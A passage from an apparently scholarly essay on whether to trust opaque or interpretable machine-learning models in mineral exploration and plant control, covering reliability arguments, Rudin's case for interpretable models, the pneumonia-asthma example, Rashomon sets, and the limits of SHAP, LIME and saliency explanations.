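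Ore deposits are very different from psychiatric patients, so a direct test of geologists is more relevant. In *What do you think this is?*, Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007) collected 412 interpretations of one seismic section, an image of underground layers made from reflected sound waves. The participants were geoscientists at conferences, workshops and universities in Europe, North America and the Middle East. Nobody knows the full answer for a real section, so Bond and colleagues generated an artificial one from a computer model. In the model, the rocks had first been stretched and then compressed along the same fault, which geologists call inversion.

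Only 21% of the participants recognised inversion anywhere in the section, and 23% marked the three main strands of the fault. The most common answer, at 26%, was compression alone. Participants with more than 15 years' experience did no better than students, as 76% of each group gave a wrong answer. Two of these experienced participants marked the same features as faults, although the model had no faults there. Each drew the type of fault they specialised in, one compressional and the other extensional.

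The test was harder than ordinary work because Bond and colleagues did not tell participants where the section came from, asked for only one interpretation, and gave them no further data to test it. The image also allowed several geologically sound interpretations. Bond and colleagues could not identify a geological setting in 32% of the answers and counted these as wrong. Excluding them raises the share of correct answers from 21% to about 31%, which is still low. The experiment shows that experts can disagree widely and be wrong, but it does not show that a machine-learning model would have done better, because none was given the image. A network trained on interpretations like these could learn the experts' mistakes.

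The participants' methods mattered more than their years of experience. Of those who used one technique, such as tracing faults or sketching how the rocks had moved, 13% were right, compared with 25% of those who used two and 52% of the 31 people who used three. Bond and colleagues suspect that the number of techniques reflects how closely someone examined the data. A company might therefore improve its geologists' judgments by changing how they work. It should compare a model with geologists working in the best way the company can afford, rather than with one person's quick reading.

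The commercial record of expert-led exploration is also poor. Caers calls the global industry a money-losing enterprise and reports that new discoveries have fallen over two decades even though investment has risen. This is partly because companies have already found many of the deposits exposed at the surface, and the rest are harder to find. But Caers mainly blames the habit of turning survey data into one picture of the subsurface and giving that picture one interpretation. He shows that many pictures can fit the same electromagnetic survey equally well. CSEG Recorder's *Interview with Clare Bond* similarly warns that failing to consider other interpretations can lead to a dry well or a missed opportunity. Caers wants experts to state several competing hypotheses and then collect the data most likely to rule some out, with AI helping to plan the work. If he is right, the best alternative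 to following an opaque model may be a better procedure for using experts.

### Whether a good record carries over

A reliability figure describes a class of cases, and people can choose the class in different ways. Suppose a model has classified 1,000 test cells, 900 of them near known mines and 100 beneath thick cover. It correctly classified 95% of the cells near mines and 60% of the covered ones, or 91.5% overall. A company that plans to drill under cover should ignore the overall figure and use 60%. It might then ask about covered cells with the same rock type, and then about those at the same depth. Each restriction makes the cells more like the planned hole but leaves fewer test results. Every prediction belongs to many classes, and a process can be reliable in some of them and unreliable in others. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism.

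Reliability can also change over time. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine an algorithm that rates how severe a patient's cancer is. When a scan is unclear, it correctly predicts severe cancer for people who live near a toxic factory. The factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps making the same prediction. Doctors may not notice, because a patient who has had an unnecessary operation looks like one whom the operation saved. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the error. They also see a weakness in the comparison with aspirin, because aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

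A maintenance model's errors could go unnoticed in the same way, since engineers who replace a pump early never learn how long it would have lasted. Drillers do learn that a prediction was wrong when the hole turns out to be barren.

Defenders of the argument have several replies. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma deny that computational reliabilism is a fixed recipe. They say people can add new evidence of reliability, such as a measure of the model's own uncertainty, and can trust a model more or less depending on how strong the evidence is. They also expect doctors to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good. London addresses the same problem by proposing to limit models to validated uses, and he would have developers look for the conditions in which accuracy breaks down. Experts can have this problem too, since a geologist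 trained in one mountain belt may misread another.

These replies work well when a company knows which differences between two districts matter, but it may not know. Suppose a model depends on a quirk of the instrument that surveyed the first district. Geologists who compare the rocks will find the two districts alike and expect the model to be as reliable in the second. They can discover the error by drilling barren holes, or perhaps earlier and more cheaply by examining what the model responds to. People can measure how reliable a model has been without understanding it, but understanding it can give them evidence of how reliable it will be somewhere new. In the drilling example, that evidence would help the company estimate *q*. Durán and Jongsma's position on this point is unsettled. Véliz and colleagues note that the pair's original article says in one place that transparency is necessary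 but not sufficient for establishing reliability, and in another that reliability does not require transparency.

### Losses that fall on other people

Comparing expected losses ignores who suffers them. This matters most in a plant, where a failure can harm people who never accepted the risk. Suppose an opaque controller saves a chemical plant $2 million a year in energy but raises the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The added expected loss is $0.9 million a year, so the expected net gain is $1.1 million a year. But the company keeps the savings, while its workers and neighbours face ten times the risk of an accident.

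The company would also be unlikely to detect the added risk. Even the more dangerous controller would have a 99% chance of completing a ten-year trial without an accident. The claim that people can measure reliability without understanding the model is therefore weakest for rare disasters, where engineers need other evidence about what the controller might do.

Durán and Jongsma, who defend computational reliabilism, hold that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor's action, because someone must still deliberate about what is desirable. Véliz and colleagues reply that an opaque model can make this deliberation harder. If an algorithm recommends a course of chemotherapy, doctor and patient may be unable to tell how it weighs a longer life against less pain, and the patient's consent is then poorly informed. A plant controller can contain similar trade-offs,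 for instance between saving steam and keeping the pressure well below its limit. The company can publish the trade-offs its engineers set deliberately, even if the rest of the controller is opaque. But if the controller learned a trade-off from past operating data, the engineers may not know what it is, and in that case neither they nor the plant's neighbours can decide whether it is acceptable.

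## The argument that high stakes require an interpretable model

The plant's engineers would not face this difficulty if their controller were simple enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should look for such a model before they accept an opaque one, and that they will usually find one. Her argument has three premises:

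1. An opaque model can contain serious errors that a knowledgeable person would catch by reading an interpretable one.
2. For most high-stakes problems, a developer who makes the effort can build an interpretable model about as accurate as the best opaque one.
3. That effort costs less than acting on a flawed model.

Rudin calls a model interpretable if its developer has restricted its form so that people can use it or so that it respects what they know about the field. For example, a developer might require that a score never fall as the soil's copper content rises. Models for tables of measurements are often restricted to a few terms, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. An opaque model with a separate program to explain it does not qualify, since the explanation may differ from what the model computes.

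One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model of three short rules that use only age, sex and number of past offences, and it was about as accurate on data from a Florida county. A long form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). This is good evidence that a simple model can match a complicated-looking one, but COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it.

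### The pneumonia model

The best-known example of an error found by reading a model is the pneumonia case that London discussed. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

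The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. A less accurate system, which learned explicit rules, had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Nobody saw this rule in a neural network, but the researchers inferred that the networks had learned it too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For instance, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had the same asthma error but let them correct it by changing one weight.

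As with the inspected pumps, testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the error. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with the intensive care they usually receive, but 25% would die if doctors sent them home. A model that predicts 5% will match the records held back for testing almost perfectly, while one that predicts 25%, the figure doctors need when deciding whom to admit, will look badly wrong. A larger test would favor the first model even more reliably. In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients and said that, even with an AUC of 0.95, it would not be safe until an expert had understood and edited it.

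Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of its datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. The model has the form

score = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

where *b* is a constant, each *f*ᵢ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. A standard formula turns the total into a probability. A doctor can look at each of the 56 curves and maps separately. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly above those of two opaque methods, random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with it.

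The additive model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and Caruana and colleagues could remove the effect by deleting one curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for such edits, calls this a conservative correction because asthma may well raise the risk. Another remedy is to retrain the model with a missing feature that is closely correlated with asthma. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) predicts that the retrained model would show asthma by itself raising the risk.

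The researchers found more suspect patterns when they read the new model. A history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also appeared to protect patients, perhaps because patients with these conditions too received earlier or more aggressive care. According to the abstract of Caruana's AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s rule-based system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, though the neural network probably had. Reading one model therefore does not reveal everything a more accurate model has learned from the same data. If the researchers had corrected the asthma error and then used the network, they would probably have left the other errors in place.

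The original model is still suitable for some purposes. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they get. London largely agrees but would test the decision in a trial, while Caruana would have an expert edit the model first. If an engineer saw a curve from the pump model in which risk fell with age, they would probably ask about inspections before anyone stopped doing them.

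### Learning where people have drilled

Missing measurements can mislead a model too. In the pneumonia data, a blood test that nobody had ordered usually appeared as a zero. The additive model learned that a zero meant lower risk, probably because doctors do not order the test for patients who seem healthy. Geologists similarly take more samples where they expect a deposit, so whether a cell has any samples is a clue to what they already believed.

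Suppose a district has 10,000 cells and 50 known deposits. Companies have densely sampled 1,000 of the cells, which contain 45 of the deposits. A model that ignores geology and gives every densely sampled cell a high score and every other cell a low one will have an AUC of about 0.90. It will do about as well on cells held back at random, because they have the same sampling pattern. But it gives the same score to all 9,000 cells where a company might make a new discovery, so it can't help the company choose among them.

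No developer would build this model on purpose, but a network could approximate it. If the data show zero copper wherever nobody has sampled, the network can learn to treat zero as a sign of barren ground. It could also recognise well-explored ground by the finer detail of its surveys. In an additive model, a geologist might notice that the score drops sharply at exactly zero copper, or that it rises with the number of samples nearby. This is harder to notice if the effect is spread over dozens of features, none of which looks suspicious alone.

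Developers sometimes find such shortcuts in opaque models as well. Rudin cites researchers who noticed that their neural network for chest X-rays was using the word "portable", printed on images from mobile machines, instead of the medical content. She argues that the problem could not have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, but these researchers noticed it in an opaque one. Her case is stronger if the claim is that interpretable models help people find such errors more easily and earlier, rather than that people cannot find them any other way.

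### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

Even if being able to read a model helps, a company might not want to give up accuracy for it. Rudin's answer relies partly on the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for his observation that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. He took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

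Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea precise. Let *L*(*f*) be the average error of a model *f* on the training data, and let *f*\* be the model with the lowest error in some class of models. For a small margin θ, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class for which

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ.

If the best model has an error of 10% and the margin is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class with an error of 11% or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that fall in this set.

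A large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are good, and 526 simple models are scattered at random through the class. The chance that none of the simple models is good is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the class were good, it would need about 5,200 simple models to keep that chance at 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues use random scattering as an illustration and acknowledge that it is artificial. Their more realistic proof requires that every good complex model have a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model cause only a small change in its error. They say most of the conditions are not easy to verify in practice.

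*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a practical way to judge whether the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well on the data, is large. A developer runs several very different algorithms, such as neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, on the same data. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model in it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise in the world causes the Rashomon effect, so a large Rashomon set and a real trade-off between accuracy and simplicity should not generally occur together.

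The noise in exploration data seems encouraging, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Semenova and colleagues mostly measure the set by error on the training data. With only 45 drill holes, many models will fit well, including some that have learned a shortcut and will fail elsewhere. Second, "simple" in their random-scattering example means only that a model belongs to a smaller class, which doesn't guarantee that a geologist could read it.

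Rudin's most relevant evidence for industry comes from predicting failures in New York City's power grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, cable records going back to the 1890s and results from a new manhole inspection programme. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct problems in the data and discover false assumptions about how it had arisen, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found had few terms. A comparison on a fixed dataset would miss the benefit of interpretability, because developers could not use what they learned from one model to improve the data for the next.

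The medical evidence is mixed. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using nearly 4,000 features. The additive model had an AUC of 0.7833, compared with 0.7835 for boosted trees. But the additive model had over 4,000 terms, so to show that it was readable, the researchers presented the six most important terms for each of three patients. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) claims that for many problems there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But in *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), models with few terms did worse than neural networks at modelling children's asthma attacks in coastal Virginia, though they did reveal which risks compounded each other, such as sulphur dioxide and temperature. A developer has to build both kinds of model to find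 out whether the interpretable one is less accurate.

### Interpretable methods for prospectivity

Geologists already have interpretable methods for combining evidence layers. One of them, weights of evidence, has been in use since the 1980s and applies Bayes' rule to each layer. It gives a layer a positive weight where a feature is present,

*W*⁺ = ln [ P(feature | deposit) / P(feature | no deposit) ],

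and a corresponding weight, usually negative, where the feature is absent. The geologist starts with the log odds of a deposit in an average cell and adds the weight from each layer.

In the district with 50 deposits in 10,000 cells, each cell starts with a 0.5% chance of holding a deposit. Suppose 2,000 cells lie near a fault and contain 30 of the deposits. Then 60% of cells with deposits are near a fault, compared with 19.8% of cells without, so being near a fault multiplies the odds by 3.03 and *W*⁺ is 1.11. If 1,000 cells have high soil copper and contain 25 deposits, high copper multiplies the odds by 5.10. A cell with both features then has a 7.2% chance of holding a deposit, and anyone can check how much each layer contributed to that figure.

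The addition is valid only if the layers are independent of each other, both among cells with deposits and among cells without them. If faults carry copper-rich fluids to the surface whether or not there is ore below, then high soil copper near a fault partly repeats the evidence from the fault, and 7.2% is too high. The method also learns from known deposits, so a layer that records where people have sampled would get a large positive weight, though the geologist would be able to see it.

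*MineTRACE* applies a similar additive method to eight metals across Western Australia. It has ten "experts", which are fixed scoring rules named after the evidence they use. Three cover soil and rock chemistry, four cover geophysical measurements such as gravity and magnetism, and three cover mapped geology, including distance to faults. Each rule compares its measurements with typical background values and returns a score between 0 and 1. The final score is a weighted average, with the weights fitted to how well each rule separates known deposits from background locations. A rule without enough data gives no score. The chemistry rules, for example, need at least three samples within 10 kilometres, so that the system does not treat unsampled ground as barren.

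The developers used AUC to test the system's ranking, with 30 held-back deposits and 200 background sites for each metal. The results depended heavily on which background sites they chose.

| Background sites or test | Average of eight metals | Nickel | Copper | Manganese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random locations | 0.919 | 0.990 | 0.861 | 0.802 |
| More than 50 km from any known site | 0.945 | 0.994 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
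| Known sites of other metals | 0.810 | 0.946 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| Fitted in the south, tested in the north | 0.684 | 0.917 | 0.576 | 0.257 |

Random locations are often in sparsely sampled ground, so a model can tell them from deposits partly by how well each area has been explored. The developers consider the last two tests more realistic. The system still performs well on nickel in both, but in the north its results are close to guessing for copper and much worse than guessing for manganese, so it tended to rank northern manganese deposits below background sites. This is possibly because the system learns from the data whether a high or a low value of each measurement is favourable, and what is favourable in the south may be unfavourable in the north. A geologist could check this explanation directly in *MineTRACE*, but it was the test that revealed the problem.

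The developers also scored six gold discoveries that companies announced between 2023 and 2025, after the system's data ended. Five were in the top 13% of the state, and the sixth was near the 65th percentile. At one of them, Mustang, the nearest catalogued gold deposit was about 53 kilometres away and the local gold chemistry was weak. Mustang's score came mainly from gravity data, suitable host rocks and nearby structures, which a geologist could have assessed before anyone drilled. The developers say six early-stage finds are too few for statistical validation. The finds were also in places where companies had already chosen to look for gold, so a model that only recognised known gold regions would have ranked many of them highly too.

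*MineTRACE* shows that an interpretable system can cover a whole state and several kinds of data. It does not show that such a system performs as well as an opaque one, because the developers did not run an opaque model on the same tests.

### Images and seismic volumes

Evidence layers turn exploration data into a table with meaningful columns, and Rudin's accuracy claim has the most support for this kind of data. In a seismic volume or a satellite image, by contrast, a single pixel has no geological meaning. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them.

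She replies that developers can build interpretable reasoning into the network itself. She describes a network for identifying birds that finds typical parts of each species in its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new picture with these prototypes and adds up the similarities to choose a species. The network uses these comparisons to compute its answer, rather than producing them afterwards as an explanation. Such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on.

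A seismic version might show a geologist that part of a new section resembles a known fault. But the prototypes themselves could be wrong, because the geoscientists in Bond and colleagues' experiment disagreed about which faults were in a single image, while people largely agree on what a sparrow looks like. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a geologist can see which two patches it matched without knowing why.

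Another option is to use the opaque model only for a step whose result people can check. *QueryPlot* uses a language model to compare written descriptions of mapped rock units with a geologist's query, such as "dolostone and limestone in a carbonate platform sequence". The geologist cannot see how the model computes the similarity, but can compare the resulting evidence layer with the geological map before using it. The layer can then be an input to weights of evidence or another interpretable method. If it is used in a neural network instead, as *QueryPlot* also allows, the last step is opaque too.

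### Whether readers can tell an error from a discovery

Doctors recognised the asthma error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Other oddities in the same model were harder to judge. Predicted risk jumped at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether doctors treated patients over 85 differently or the jump was an artefact of the model. Geologists will face this problem more often because their theories are weaker. A strange curve may come from a sampling quirk or from a type of deposit that nobody has recognised. A geologist who deletes every surprising term will remove some errors but will also limit the model to what geologists already believe.

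An interpretable model can also make people too confident in its explanation. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) notes that Breiman used the Rashomon effect as a warning against drawing conclusions from simple models that fit well. If one short rule based on faults and soil copper predicts as well as another based on magnetism and rock type, neither rule's accuracy shows what controls the ore. This is a reason to show geologists several good rules instead of one. The problem doesn't justify preferring a neural network because, according to the paper, it is worse for more flexible models.

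Rudin welcomes this multiplicity. If many models are equally accurate, a domain expert can choose the one that best fits what is known about the field. She also accepts that the features in a predictive model need not be causes. Her reply works when the expert has independent knowledge. Without it, the expert may choose the model that confirms an existing belief, and the model's good test results will make that belief look better supported than it is.

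### The cost of giving up an opaque model

The 1990s researchers may have given up useful accuracy by being cautious. On the dataset where the networks had an AUC of 0.86, logistic regression ranked 77 of every 100 pairs of patients correctly, compared with 86 for the networks. Better ranking could have helped doctors admit more of the patients who needed hospital care. The later additive model suggests that the researchers could have avoided much of this loss if the method had been available to them.

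In the earlier drilling example, a hole costs $1 million and a discovery is worth $50 million. Suppose an opaque model finds a deposit in 3% of holes and an interpretable one in 2.5%. The expected profit per hole is $0.5 million with the opaque model and $0.25 million with the interpretable one, so over 40 holes a company that insists on the interpretable model gives up $10 million. Now let *r* be the probability that the opaque model relies on a hidden shortcut that would reduce its success rate to 1% in the new district. If geologists would have caught any such shortcut in the interpretable model, the opaque model is better only when

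0.5(1 − *r*) − 0.5*r* > 0.25,

that is, when *r* is below 25%. If the interpretable model were as accurate as the opaque one, any chance of a shortcut would count against the opaque model. The calculation exaggerates the danger in exploration, where a company can stop after a run of barren holes, and understates it in a plant, where the shortcut may first show itself in an accident.

Rudin doubts that the accuracy gap is often real. She argues that if an opaque model finds hidden patterns, a well-built interpretable model could probably find them too. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model, though the work she cites is in healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance, not in interpreting rock. She concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them.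 She thinks the extra analysis still costs less than a flawed model when the stakes are high. That is plausible for a company about to spend $36 million on drilling, but less so for a small plant that wants to forecast when to service a fan.

She suggests two possible rules for governments. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. She acknowledges that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A mining company could write the weaker rule into its contracts without waiting for a law. It would then know whether choosing the interpretable model meant giving up half a percentage point of accuracy or nothing. The company should have someone other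 than the vendor build the interpretable model, because the vendor has little incentive to make it look good. The company could not learn *r* from the comparison, because a shortcut can raise a model's score on the tests used.

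## What explanations of a model's output can establish

A company that wants to keep an accurate opaque model can still use post-hoc explanations to look for shortcuts the model relies on. A separate program produces these explanations after the model has given its output. The main kinds are Shapley-value attributions, saliency maps, surrogate models and counterfactuals.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

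SHAP, the most widely known attribution method, takes its arithmetic from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings according to what each player adds. Here the players are the model's features and the winnings are its score. *Synergising Local Geo-Environmental Characteristics with Spatial Context for Enhancing Landslide Susceptibility Mapping* (2026), which applies SHAP to landslide maps, gives the contribution of feature *i* as

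φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *M* is the number of features, the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score to expect from the model when one knows only the features in *S*. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which someone could learn the features.

Suppose a model scores a cell 0.6 if it is near a fault and has high soil copper, 0.2 if it has only the copper, and 0 otherwise. The four combinations of fault and copper are equally common in the district, so the average score is 0.2. A geologist wants to know why one cell scored 0.6. Learning that it is near a fault raises the expected score from 0.2 to 0.3, and learning about the copper then raises it to 0.6. In the other order, copper raises the expected score from 0.2 to 0.4, and the fault adds the last 0.2. SHAP averages the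 two orders:

- fault: ½ (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15
- copper: ½ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.25

These contributions plus the average of 0.2 equal the score of 0.6. The average and the contributions always add up to the score, even for a model trained on shuffled labels, so the match is no evidence that the model is right.

The explanation also depends on what the cell is compared with. In a district where every cell is near a fault and half have high copper, the average score is 0.3. The model still gives the cell a score of 0.6, but SHAP now attributes the whole difference from the average to copper and none of it to the fault.

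When features are correlated, the formula can also credit a feature that the model doesn't use. The model in the earlier example scores cells only by how densely companies have sampled them. Suppose the densely sampled cells are exactly those with high copper readings, so that learning either fact reveals the score. If a cell scores 0.6 against an average of 0.2, the formula credits copper and sampling density with 0.2 each. A geologist who sees copper among the top features may be wrongly reassured that the model has learned some geology.

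Some versions of SHAP avoid this error by combining feature values from different cells, and would correctly give copper no credit. But this requires scoring cells that do not occur in the data, such as an unsampled cell with a high copper reading. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats this as a general failing of methods that alter the inputs, because a model's response to unrealistic data may not reflect how it handles real cases.

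### Saliency maps, surrogates and counterfactuals

The simplest saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Gradients can miss features that matter. If a score rises with soil copper up to 500 parts per million and then levels off, the gradient at 2,000 is zero, although copper is the reason the score is high. The integrated gradients method deals with this by adding up the gradients at small steps between a baseline, such as a blank image, and the real input.

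A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the opaque one. LIME, the best-known surrogate method, creates thousands of altered copies of a single case, has the opaque model score them, and fits a linear model to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The slopes of the linear model are the explanation, and they hold only near that case. Suppose a score rises with arsenic up to 200 parts per million and falls after that. LIME will give arsenic a positive slope for a cell at 100 and a negative slope for a cell at 300. If it draws its copies from a wide range around 200, the slope may be close to zero, as if arsenic had almost no effect.

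A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would change the output. If the company drills cells that score above 0.5, the geologist's cell would drop off the list if it were far from a fault (score 0.2) or if its copper were low (score 0). Both counterfactuals are correct, so a program that returns only one gives the geologist an incomplete explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that different algorithms can give different counterfactuals for the same loan applicant.

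All these methods describe how a model responds to its inputs, but they add no new evidence about the rock. If a laboratory had contaminated the arsenic samples, SHAP could correctly show that arsenic raised the score, and the geologist would still be misled. Other evidence has to establish Sullivan's link between the model and what it represents.

### Checking explanations against the model

An explanation that is faithful to the model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this in two ways. The first test replaces a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The second compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them.

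Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even after every layer was randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values soon became unrelated to the originals, but the maps still visibly showed the bird in the picture after much of the network was randomised. A geologist shown a seismic section with its faults highlighted could therefore be looking at edges in the image rather than anything the network had learned.

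Later work made conclusions about particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the data. Guided backpropagation also passed on tasks designed so that the network had to attend to one of several objects. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new image model, whose maps change considerably when its parameters are randomised. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map may still be inaccurate.

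A more demanding check is to change a feature and see whether the model responds as the explanation predicts. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied this check to 116 features inside a language model. With a linear classifier, SHAP's values had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the measured effects and roughly zero with their direction. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. Features of a language model are very different from soil assays, but *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) also found, on ordinary tables of data, that neither SHAP nor LIME got the direction of change entirely right. A geologist relying on an explanation that gets the direction wrong could conclude that the model treats arsenic as a sign of barren ground when it actually treats it as a sign of gold.

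Researchers have not settled how to score faithfulness. One common measure removes the features an explanation ranks highest and records how far the prediction falls. Another checks whether the feature contributions add up to the model's output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to add up pass automatically. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A vendor who reports a high faithfulness score should therefore say which measure it used and why that measure suits the task.

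### When explanations disagree

Companies often run several explanation methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, measuring, among other things, the share of top features that two methods had in common and the share that also had the same rank and sign.

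Agreement between explanation methods varied widely with the type of data. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top words the same rank. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model, so methods are likely to disagree more about a large network with dozens of evidence layers as input.

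Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

The newer studies find instability even within a single method. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) measured how robust explanations of a neural network were and excluded SHAP and LIME from its main analysis because both scored below 0.50, its threshold for high instability. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) sorted numerical data into bins, as a geologist might sort copper values into low, medium and high. This changed LIME's attributions but hardly changed the measure of how well its linear rule fitted the model, so a user who checked only the fit would not have noticed.

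Two models can also make the same predictions but have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) traces this disagreement to the type of model. Such disagreement is another consequence of the Rashomon effect, but it does not always occur. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, 27 models of wine quality had the same top feature for nearly every wine, though that dataset was fairly simple.

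When methods for explaining a model's output disagree, one response is to train the model so that they agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This would spare users some confusion. But two methods can share a mistake, and once a model is trained to produce agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that either method is right.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

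Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people make better decisions with it. To measure this, an experiment needs a group that sees the model's advice without an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that advice alone generally made people more accurate, but the evidence that explanations added any further benefit was inconclusive. Without the advice-only group, the whole gain would have appeared to come from the explanations.

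The best recent summary is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It covers classification tasks and expresses effects in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be compared.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation against no advice (4,589 participants) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
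| Advice with explanation against advice alone (7,706 participants) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

If people averaged 70% correct with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would raise the average to 70.9%. The true effect may be smaller, because it was 0.28 in the studies at high risk of bias and only 0.05 in those at low risk. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between types of explanation were not statistically significant. Of 13 studies in the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved doctors' performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

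An average gain in accuracy can also hide a failure to catch errors. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they cannot tell its good advice from its bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) separated greater reliance on a model from better judgment of its advice in a preregistered experiment. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw written explanations, and some saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications.

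| | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Without separate assessments | 69.8% | 41.9% |
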